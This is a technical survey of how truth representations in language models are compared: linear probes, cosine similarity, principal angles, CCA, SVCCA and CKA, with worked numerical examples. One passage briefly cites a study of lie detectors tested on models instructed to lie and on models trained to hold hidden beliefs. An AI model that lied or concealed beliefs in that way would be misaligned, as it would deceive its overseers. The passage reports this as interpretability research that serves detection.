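# Comparing truth representations in language models as subspaces rather than single directions

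## Activations, probes, directions and subspaces

A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. In many models, activations differ in a regular way between true and false statements, and researchers call this pattern a truth representation. They look for it by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations. A linear probe corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, so researchers often use the term "truth direction". When two datasets or methods yield different directions, researchers usually measure the angle between them to decide whether they have found the same representation.

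A wide angle between two directions may mean that they represent unrelated features or different aspects of the same one. Several studies have found that true and false statements separate within a subspace of two or more dimensions, and two directions in the same subspace can be at right angles. Comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem but introduces others, mostly related to how the subspaces were obtained.

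### From statements to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In most truth studies, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses activations from layer 12 of Meta's LLaMA3-8B, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

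The statements come from labelled lists. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement per city. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. A second list uses the same template with "not" inserted. The researcher feeds the statements to the model one at a time and saves the activation at the end of each. This gives a table with one row per statement, one column per activation dimension and a true/false label for each row.

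Marks and Tegmark had evidence for looking at the end of the statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in single activations from a run where the city was Toronto, and measured how much each swap changed the model's preference for answering "TRUE". Apart from those at the city's tokens and the position where the model gives its answer, the swaps that mattered were at the statement's last word and the full stop after it.

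### Two ways to fit a probe

A linear probe is a weight vector w. It scores an activation x by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, written w·x, and a higher score means "more likely true". The simplest choice of w is the difference of class means,

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The usual alternative is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

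The two methods can give different directions on the same data because of covariance. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how much coordinates vary together. In an example with only two coordinates, each has variance 1 within the true group and within the false group, and the covariance between them is 0.8, so a statement that is high on one tends to be high on the other. The two group means lie 2 units apart along the first coordinate, so δ = (2, 0). The second coordinate alone carries no information about truth, but it predicts the noise in the first, so a classifier can separate the groups better by subtracting some of the second coordinate from the first. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data with equal covariance in both groups and unlimited examples, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression arrives at the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which here is (1, −0.8) up to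 length.

To grade a direction, researchers often use the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 5, 3 and 2, and two false ones score 4 and 1. Of the six true-false pairs, four have the true statement on top, so the AUROC is 0.67. Chance is 0.5. A value near 0 means that the direction separates the groups well, in reverse order. Bürger and colleagues found a direction of exactly this sort, with an AUROC close to one on affirmative statements and close to zero on negated ones. (They call the affirmative or negated form of a statement its polarity.)

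For Gaussian scores, the AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the two-coordinate example, the difference-of-means direction has s = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92, and the logistic regression direction has s = 3.3 and an AUROC of 0.99.

Logistic regression does not necessarily find the better truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also added their probe directions to a model's activations while it judged Spanish-English translations, to test whether it would label false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on the city statements, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although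 the two probes classify the translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55).

### Why compare probes, and what the cosine measures

One reason to compare probes is that methods that work without labels can return several candidate directions, some of which track something other than truth. These methods search for a direction that obeys a logical rule, for example that a statement and its negation receive opposite verdicts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features satisfy the rule behind a leading method of this type. The problem also appears in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for factual correctness on LIAR, a set of political claims, and all but one gave answers closer to the political leaning of the claims. Someone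 with thirty statements whose truth they are sure of can use them to sort good candidates from bad. But thirty labels give only limited evidence for choosing among twenty candidates, so if eight of the twenty are nearly the same, it helps to know that beforehand.

The same question comes up whenever a probe trained on one dataset is used on another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Every detector that reads activations performed much worse on the trained models. A comparison that predicted such a drop with little compute would be useful.

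The standard comparison is the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far from chance. At the other end, the two probes in the example above, (1, 0) and (1, −0.8), have a cosine of 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees. They come from the same data with the same labels, so an angle of that size need not point to two different features.

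Plain cosine also counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Compare the weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) on activations whose third coordinate is constant. Their cosine is 0.32, yet their scores differ only by a fixed amount and rank all statements identically. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, correct for this by weighting with the covariance:

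cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

This covariance-weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data used to estimate Σ, and in the example it is 1. In a test on ten truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, each probe was compared with a reference probe trained on the target data. A linear fit on the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC on the target, against 44% for plain cosine. With a difference-of-means probe as the reference, the weighted cosine accounted for only 79%. The method also needs labelled examples from the target dataset, which users often lack.

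### The single truth direction and the negation problem

Marks and Tegmark gave the fullest early statement of the single-direction view. They argued that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly, in a way that carries over between topics. Their main evidence was that probes trained on one topic worked on another. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified Spanish-English translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever fitting method they used. They also checked that the probes were not just detecting how probable a text is. Among negated statements about cities, truth and probability are negatively correlated (−0.63), and probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on datasets with this pattern.

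A later check supports the transfer result more than the accuracies within single datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the letters and words of the statements, without access to the model. It scored 0.97 to 0.99 within the number datasets, so a high probe score there is weak evidence that the model represents truth. When trained on the numbers and tested on the translations, the classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes reach 0.97. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a linear separation could arise. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and later came to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions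 of the text that followed.

In June 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) cast doubt on the idea of one truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements in LLaMA 30b and tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Marks and Tegmark's paper, which came slightly later, was partly a reply to this work.

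| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, trained on affirmative statements only | Negated facts, with the affirmative facts and negated company statements added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes scored 37%, which is below chance and suggests that the signal they used was partly reversed by negation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth on the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Their label-free probes scored only 50% to 57% and mostly detected the negation itself. The supervised probes were small nonlinear networks with no single weight vector, so they can't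 be compared with probes in later work by cosine similarity.

Marks and Tegmark found the same problem in the geometry of the model's activations. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the axis that separates true from false city statements is roughly perpendicular to the axis that does so for their negations. The two axes point in opposite directions in earlier layers and align in later ones. They suggested that this pattern comes from two features. One correlates with truth in both sets. The other might be something like "close association" between a city and a country, which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

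A little algebra shows how far this goes. Call the first feature's contribution g and the second's p, and let them be perpendicular. The gap between true and false is then g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones, and the cosine between the two gaps is

(‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖p‖²).

The cosine between the two gaps is close to −1 when p dominates, 0 when g and p are equally strong, and close to 1 when g dominates. These are the three stages seen across the layers. Both gaps lie in the plane of g and p at every stage, so the cosine changes from nearly −1 to nearly 1 while the plane stays the same. Bürger and colleagues later identified a two-dimensional truth subspace of this form in several models.

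How well probes generalize across negation may also depend on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, but shared in the 70B model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) builds on a similar hypothesis, that generalization across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Its test counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

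### What one dataset can and cannot identify

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding them. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the horizontal plane. An orthonormal basis for that plane consists of perpendicular vectors of length 1, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Projection onto the plane keeps the part of a vector that lies in it, so (2, 3, 5) becomes (2, 3, 0). A plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases. Rotating the one above by 45 degrees within the plane gives another basis for the same plane, but each new basis vector has a cosine of about 0.71, in absolute value, with each old one.

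A single dataset with a true/false label does not yield such a plane. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess only if the class means differ. With two classes, there is only one difference between means, δ. Projecting the activations onto the dimensions perpendicular to δ removes that difference, so no linear probe can recover the label from that data. Each fitting method gives one direction for a two-class dataset, however many dimensions the model uses to represent truth.

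Further dimensions have to come from something else, which may be statement type, as with the affirmative and negated cities, or the use of several datasets, each with its own δ. Ten datasets almost always give a ten-dimensional span, even if the model has one truth direction and the rest is noise, because ten vectors estimated from finite samples are almost never linearly dependent. The important quantity is how much of the variation among the ten vectors falls in each dimension. The span can also mix directions general to all domains with directions specific to one, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that the two kinds can coexist.

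The extra dimensions may instead come from the procedure. A researcher can train a probe, project its direction out of the activations, train another on what remains, and repeat. Later probes can still work on a single dataset because a logistic regression direction usually differs from δ, so projecting it out removes only part of the gap between the means. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves 1.25 of the original 2 units, and a second probe still reaches an AUROC of about 0.75. The procedure returns two orthogonal probes that both beat chance, even though the data contain only one difference between true and false. A researcher can get a ten-dimensional "truth subspace" by running ten rounds of this on one dataset or by taking one δ from each of ten datasets. The first subspace depends heavily on the fitting method and on when the researcher stopped, while the second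 depends heavily on the topics and sentence forms in the datasets. Any of these choices could cause a low overlap between the two.

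## Principal angles between two subspaces

Suppose two studies of truth each find a plane in the activations of the same model at the same layer. The cosine between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other depends on which directions the researcher picks. Principal angles, which the mathematician Camille Jordan introduced in 1875, depend only on the two subspaces. There is one angle for each dimension of the smaller subspace.

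### The closest pair, then the next closest

Let S and T be subspaces with dimensions p and q, where p is no larger than q. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in S and a unit vector in T. The second, θ₂, is the smallest such angle when the vector from S must be perpendicular to the one already chosen from S, and the vector from T perpendicular to the one already chosen from T. Each later angle is defined the same way, with each new vector perpendicular to all those already chosen from its subspace. This gives p angles, because S then has no dimensions left. Every angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and none is smaller than the one before it. The chosen pairs are called the principal vectors.

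Given perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, one plane is the span of e₁ and e₂, and the other is the span of e₁ and b, where b = cos 60° e₂ + sin 60° e₃. Both planes contain e₁, so θ₁ is 0. The directions perpendicular to e₁ are e₂ in the first plane and b in the second, so θ₂ is the angle between them, 60 degrees. The cosines are 1 and 0.5, and the mean of their squares is 0.625. A researcher who compared only e₁ from the first plane with b from the second would get a cosine of 0 and might conclude that the planes have nothing in common.

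Two single directions have one principal angle, whose cosine is the absolute value of the cosine between them. Principal angles therefore add no information when each study has only one probe. When one study has a single direction and the other has a plane, there is still one principal angle, and its cosine is the length of the direction's unit vector projected onto the plane. For example, a probe that has a cosine of 0.3 with each of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.42 with the plane they span.

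### Computing the angles

Nobody has to run the search literally. The standard method comes from Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*. Put an orthonormal basis of S into the columns of a matrix A, and one of T into the columns of B. The product AᵀB is then a small table of ordinary cosines, one for each pairing of a basis vector of S with a basis vector of T. A singular value decomposition writes this table as

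AᵀB = Y C Zᵀ,

where the columns of Y and of Z are perpendicular unit vectors and C is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, in decreasing order. These numbers are the singular values σᵢ, and

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(AᵀB).

In the proof, each unit vector in S is Ay and each unit vector in T is Bz, where y and z are unit vectors of coefficients. The cosine of the angle between them is yᵀ(AᵀB)z. By a general property of singular values, the maximum of this expression is the first singular value of AᵀB. Because A and B preserve right angles, each new vector in S or T is perpendicular to the earlier ones exactly when its coefficient vector is perpendicular to theirs. Under that restriction, the maximum is the next singular value. The columns of AY and BZ are the principal vectors.

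In the example, AᵀB has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the basis of the second plane by 45 degrees within the plane changes all four cosines, to 0.71 and −0.71 in the top row and 0.35 and 0.35 in the bottom row. The singular values are still 1 and 0.5. The sum of the four squared cosines also stays at 1.25, because it always equals the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles.

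Rounding can hide small angles between subspaces of activations, because the cosine barely changes near 0 degrees. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every cosine above 0.998 rounds to 1, so any angle below about 3.6 degrees comes out as zero. For small angles, Björck and Golub instead compute the sines, which are the singular values of (I − BBᵀ)A, the part of A that remains after projecting out T.

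The other problem is that nearly parallel vectors determine a plane poorly. Suppose two truth directions have a cosine of 0.98. If each is off by 1% of its length, in opposite directions, the plane through them can tilt by almost 6 degrees. Björck and Golub show that this sensitivity grows with the condition number of the matrix formed from the original vectors (the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value), which is about 10 here. Probes trained on similar datasets may well be this close to parallel.

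### Single-number summaries

Papers often reduce the list of angles to one number. The table applies six such summaries to four invented pairs of ten-dimensional subspaces.

| Pair of subspaces | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Mean angle | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Projection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction shared, nine perpendicular | 0° | 90° | 81° | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.24 |
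| All ten angles 71.6° | 71.6° | 71.6° | 71.6° | 0.32 | 0.10 | 4.24 |
| Nine directions shared, one perpendicular | 0° | 90° | 9° | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.41 |
| All ten angles 18.4° | 18.4° | 18.4° | 18.4° | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.41 |

The smallest angle shows only whether the subspaces have some direction in common. It is 0 whether they share one direction or nine. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare subspaces for arithmetic concepts, such as the carry or the last digit of the answer, in three language models. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs were closer than expected by chance. The subspaces had a median of nine dimensions, so a pair could pass this test even if eight of the nine dimensions were unrelated.

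The largest angle has the opposite weakness, since one stray direction is enough to push it to 90 degrees, and a subspace estimated from noisy probes will usually contain one. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) recommends the largest angle as a distance between subspaces of equal dimension because it measures their worst mismatch.

The mean squared cosine uses all the angles, but it can be the same for subspaces that share one direction and subspaces that are moderately tilted in every direction. In the first case, two studies of truth might have found one common truth direction plus nine that depend on their datasets. In the second, they have no direction in common. The mean angle and the mean cosine do distinguish these two cases, but they rank the pairs in the bottom half of the table in opposite order. The subspaces with nine shared directions are closer than those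 tilted by 18.4 degrees throughout when measured by mean angle, but further apart when measured by mean cosine.

The projection distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of AAᵀ and BBᵀ, the matrices that project onto each subspace. *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) gives it as √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ), so for subspaces of equal dimension it carries the same information as the mean squared cosine. Using the largest singular value of AAᵀ − BBᵀ instead gives the sine of the largest angle, so a paper that reports a "projection distance" needs to specify which of the two it means. With ten dimensions, listing all the angles is easy and avoids the ambiguity.

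### Subspaces of different sizes

When q is larger than p, there are still only p angles, and they don't measure the extra dimensions of T. If S lies inside T, all the angles are zero, so a score that divides by the smaller dimension equals 1, as it would for two identical subspaces. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about the mean cosine they use in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) also divide by the smaller dimension when they compute the mean squared cosine in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*.

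A subspace contained in a larger one should score 1 if a researcher wants to know whether a new probe lies within a known truth subspace, but less than 1 if the question is whether two studies found the same subspace. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum of squared cosines by √(pq), where p and q are the dimensions of the two subspaces, so a plane inside a ten-dimensional subspace scores 0.45. Two ten-dimensional subspaces with every principal angle at 48 degrees also score 0.45. Readers need both dimensions and the angles to distinguish these cases.

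Adding directions to a subspace can reduce its principal angles to another subspace but cannot increase them. *Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices* (2026) calls this the monotonicity of principal angles. A truth subspace extended from two dimensions to twenty will therefore fit any other study's directions at least as well as before, even if the eighteen added directions are pure noise. If the truth subspace fills the whole activation space, every angle is zero.

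### The distance between two bases

Another way to compare subspaces of equal dimension is to subtract one basis from the other. The raw difference is useless, since it depends on the choice of basis, so the researcher first turns one basis within its own subspace until it fits the other as closely as possible. This means minimizing ‖A − BR‖ over all p-by-p rotations and reflections R, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding the square gives

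‖A − BR‖² = 2p − 2 tr(AᵀBR),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Substituting AᵀB = YCZᵀ turns the trace into a sum of the terms cos θᵢ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of ZᵀRY. That matrix is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1. Choosing R = ZYᵀ makes every diagonal entry equal to 1, and the minimum is

min ‖A − BR‖² = 2 Σ (1 − cos θᵢ).

The distance after the best rotation therefore depends only on the principal angles. In the example with angles of 0 and 60 degrees, it is 1. If the second basis were turned by 45 degrees and left unaligned, the distance between the two bases would be 1.37.

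The rotation has to stay within the subspace, because a rotation of the whole activation space could carry any p-dimensional subspace onto any other, making every distance zero. The Procrustes distance, which comes from rotating one set of activations to fit another, is a different measurement because it uses the positions of the statements.

### What random subspaces score

A score means little without the value that unrelated subspaces would reach. For the mean squared cosine the calculation is short. The sum of squared cosines equals tr(AAᵀBBᵀ). Suppose T is a random q-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, with no direction favoured. The average of BBᵀ over all such subspaces must then treat every direction alike, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is q, so it must be (q/d)I. The expected sum is therefore (q/d) tr(AAᵀ) = pq/d, and dividing by the smaller dimension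 p gives

E[mean squared cosine] = q/d,

the larger dimension divided by the dimension of the space. Only one of the two subspaces has to be random for this to hold.

With ten dimensions out of 4,096, the random baseline is 0.002, so even the mean squared cosine of 0.10 in the table is about 40 times chance. Diego-Simón and colleagues report no random baseline, but this hardly matters because each of their subspaces has one dimension per relation type, a handful at most, and chance would contribute only around 0.001 to their scores.

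Chance overlap matters a great deal for large subspaces. Fang and colleagues compare subspaces of directions that a model's activations barely use, estimated from different numbers of examples. In one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, such a subspace has 1,378 of 2,048 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would score 0.67 on the paper's measure. Any two must share at least 708 dimensions, because their dimensions add up to 2,756, which is 708 more than the whole space has.

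The smallest angle needs its own baseline because it comes from the best-matching pair of directions in the two subspaces. When A and B are random and small relative to d, the entries of AᵀB behave like independent noise with variance 1/d. The largest singular value of AᵀB, which is the cosine of the smallest angle, is then close to (√p + √q)/√d. For two 50-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.22, an angle near 77 degrees. The root mean square of the cosines is 0.11, which corresponds to 84 degrees. A researcher who expected 90 degrees between unrelated subspaces would mistake 77 degrees for a sign of overlap.

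The smallest angle expected by chance also depends on the subspaces' dimensions. It is typically about 85 degrees for two random nine-dimensional subspaces and about 64 degrees for two with 199 dimensions, the largest number that Kumar and colleagues found. They therefore drew 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions as each pair under study, and counted an overlap only if the observed angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of the random angles. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the largest angle between two random subspaces of equal dimension. For two 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, this angle is almost always within half a degree of 90, so a largest angle of 89.9 degrees is expected by chance.

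Random baselines do not always use subspaces of the same dimension as those being compared. Feucht and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for subspaces that carry the answer in tasks such as "six months after August" and plain addition. They compared the mean cosines with those of 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces, although some of their subspaces had eight dimensions. The random value is about 0.05 for two 16-dimensional subspaces, 0.04 for two eight-dimensional ones and 0.06 for one of each. These differences are too small to change their finding that the overlap is far above the baseline around layers 16 to 20.

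*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) uses a looser baseline to check whether results from brain scans replicate. It computes the angles between a fixed subspace and single random vectors, and treats any principal angle below a low percentile of these as a sign of replication. For a 50-dimensional subspace in 4,096 dimensions, the fifth percentile is 82.6 degrees, and two unrelated 50-dimensional subspaces would have roughly 15 of their 50 principal angles below that. To guard against such false positives, the method counts the whole subspace as replicated only if a majority of the angles fall below the threshold.

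These baselines all assume that unrelated subspaces could point anywhere in the space, but activations are concentrated in some directions. At the input to the first layer of Qwen2.5-3B, Fang and colleagues' measurements imply that 670 of the 2,048 dimensions hold 99% of the activations' summed squares. Two subspaces confined to those 670 dimensions would overlap by chance three times as much as the baseline predicts, and more if they favoured the few strongest directions. The same concern applies to Feucht and colleagues, who started each search inside the directions that explain most of the variance for the task but drew their random pairs from the whole space. A stricter baseline would run the full fitting procedure on shuffled labels, or on a concept that should be unrelated to truth, and measure the angles to the resulting subspaces.

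### Sign, labels and variation

A direction and its exact opposite span the same line, so the principal angle between them is zero, although their cosine of −1 shows the reversal. By this measure, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 is identical to its reverse, which has an AUROC of 0.05. This is a serious limitation when comparing truth representations, because the main failure of early probes was that their scores were partly reversed on negated statements.

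The principal angles also don't measure what each direction within the subspace does. Suppose two studies find the same plane. One labels a direction in it as the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other labels that direction as polarity-sensitive, meaning that it reverses under negation, and labels the perpendicular direction as the general one. Both principal angles are zero, yet the two general truth directions are perpendicular and at least one of the labels is wrong. The principal vectors can't show which label is right because, as Björck and Golub point out, the vectors, unlike the angles, are not always unique. When two planes coincide, any orthonormal basis of the plane is a set of principal vectors.

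Finally, an orthonormal basis gives every direction length 1, regardless of how much the activations vary along it or how far apart true and false statements lie. Suppose two studies each combine ten datasets and find the same strong truth direction plus nine directions that are mostly estimation noise. Their mean squared cosine is about 0.10, which makes the two subspaces look mostly different, even though the shared direction accounts for nearly all the separation between true and false in both. Measures that use the covariance of the activations can reflect these differences in variation.

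## Comparing what subspaces carry: CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Principal angles depend only on where two subspaces lie, so a researcher can compute them without running any statements through the model. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), its variant SVCCA, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the Procrustes distance instead compare the coordinates that the same statements receive in each subspace. Two subspaces can score as similar on these measures even when they are nearly orthogonal, or as dissimilar even when they lie close together.

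All four methods start from two matrices, X and Y, with one row per statement. Let H hold the activations, one row per statement, after subtracting each column's mean. If A and B are orthonormal bases of the subspaces S and T, then X = HA and Y = HB contain each statement's coordinates in S and T. X and Y can also be the complete activations of two layers or two models, as long as their rows refer to the same statements in the same order.

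### Two probes: the correlation of their scores

With one direction each, X is the column of scores Hu and Y is the column Hv. Over n statements, the covariance of the scores is

(Hu)ᵀ(Hv) / (n − 1) = uᵀΣv, where Σ = HᵀH / (n − 1),

and their variances are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which here gives uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv), the covariance-weighted cosine. The identity holds for any data, Gaussian or not.

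Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Their scores each have variance 101, and the covariance between them is 100 − 1 = 99, so the scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98. The two probes therefore rank the statements almost identically.

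The two probes' scores can still relate to truth in opposite ways. Suppose the first coordinate reflects the topic, and the second averages 0.9 for true statements and −0.9 for false ones. With Gaussian noise, the first probe has an AUROC of about 0.55 and the second about 0.45, so the first tends to score true statements slightly higher than false ones, and the second slightly lower. Their correlation of 0.98 comes from the topic. The second coordinate alone would have an AUROC of 0.998.

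Chance levels are also higher for score correlations than for cosines. The correlation between two random directions has a typical size of roughly 1/√D, where D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components (the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance). *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates the effective dimensionality of its truth data at below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If D is 100, the score correlations of random probes are typically about 0.1 in size, while their cosines are about 0.01.

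Probes that work will also correlate because they both follow the label. If each probe's scores for true and false statements lie s standard deviations apart, with equally many true and false statements and independent noise, the correlation between two probes is s²/(s² + 4). At s = 3.3, where each probe has an AUROC of 0.99, the correlation is 0.73, even though the two scores are unrelated within the true statements and within the false ones. To find out whether two probes share more than the label, a researcher can compute Σ within each group and average the two.

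Any measure built on scores depends on the choice of statements as well as on the two subspaces being compared. For example, the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive one, which reverses under negation, might each give noiseless scores of +1 or −1. The correlation between the two scores would then be 1 on affirmative statements, −1 on negated statements, and 0 on an equal mixture.

### CCA: the best-matching scores

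CCA extends the correlation to several dimensions. It looks for weights a and b that make the combined scores Xa and Yb correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a · bᵀΣ_YY b).

Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two tables, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between them. The second canonical correlation, ρ₂, is the largest correlation between scores that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and later ones follow the same pattern. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, where Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the columns of X and Y, so a single decomposition gives them all.

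CCA applies the principal-angle calculation to lists of n scores instead of directions in activation space. When both subspaces come from the same activations, every list of scores available in S has the form Hu for some u in S, so ρ₁ is the largest covariance-weighted cosine between a direction in S and one in T. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles under the inner product uᵀΣv instead of uᵀv. Multiplying every direction by Σ^(1/2) and then computing ordinary principal angles gives the same numbers. When S and T are each one-dimensional, the only canonical correlation is the absolute value of the correlation between their scores.

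Papers usually report the mean of the ρᵢ or the mean of their squares. Neither changes if X is multiplied by any invertible matrix, so it makes no difference whether a study supplies an orthonormal basis or the raw outputs of several probes. For the same reason, CCA does not measure how strongly the statements vary along a shared direction. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 50 directions in one representation, all of which reappear in two larger ones. One of the larger representations has 150 further directions of noise and the other has 150 further useful directions, but CCA gives the same result for both.

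### SVCCA: dropping the weak directions first

SVCCA is Raghu and colleagues' remedy. It has three steps:

1. Apply a singular value decomposition to X and to Y, and keep just enough of the top components of each to explain 99% of its variance.
2. Run CCA on the components kept.
3. Average the canonical correlations, dividing by the number of components in the smaller set.

The rule for choosing how many components to keep varies. The main text of *SVCCA* specifies 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix sums singular values instead of their squares, which keeps more components. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps exactly ten components and calls the result CCA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that an invertible transformation leaves SVCCA unchanged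 only if the same components are kept.

SVCCA drops low-variance directions on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found support for this in an image classifier, where 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer. But that network was trained to predict the same labels used to measure its accuracy. In a language model, the truth of a statement need not account for much of the variance in activations.

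The cut can remove all information about truth. Suppose a layer has 50 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 and one truth coordinate, on which true statements average 0.3 and false ones −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. A probe on the truth coordinate is almost perfect. But that coordinate's variance is only 0.1, or 0.2% of the total, so the other 50 reach the 99% threshold without it. The SVCCA score then describes only those 50, on which no probe can do better than chance. A researcher can check for this by training a truth probe on the components that remain after the cut.

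### CKA: the pattern of similarities among statements

CKA begins with pairs of statements. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between the coordinates of every two statements in the first representation, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced the measure to research on neural networks, compare the two tables by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. The sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², the total of the squared products between every feature of X and every feature of Y. Dividing by the same quantity for each representation with itself gives linear CKA:

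CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

CKA can also use other similarity functions, but Kornblith and colleagues found that these gave similar results in most experiments. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. When each subspace is a single direction, X and Y each have one column, and CKA equals the squared correlation of the two scores. In the example with variances 100 and 1, CKA is 0.96.

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the principal components of X and those of Y. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components involved. If one component has 100 times the variance of another in both representations, CKA gives its overlap with its counterpart 10,000 times as much weight.

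CKA stays the same when either representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, but other linear transformations change it. This matters when the coordinates come from probes. For example, two nearly parallel probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) on uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance define a plane. The CKA between their raw scores and the plane's orthonormal coordinates is 0.71, although both describe the same plane. A study that compares truth subspaces with CKA should convert its probes to an orthonormal basis first.

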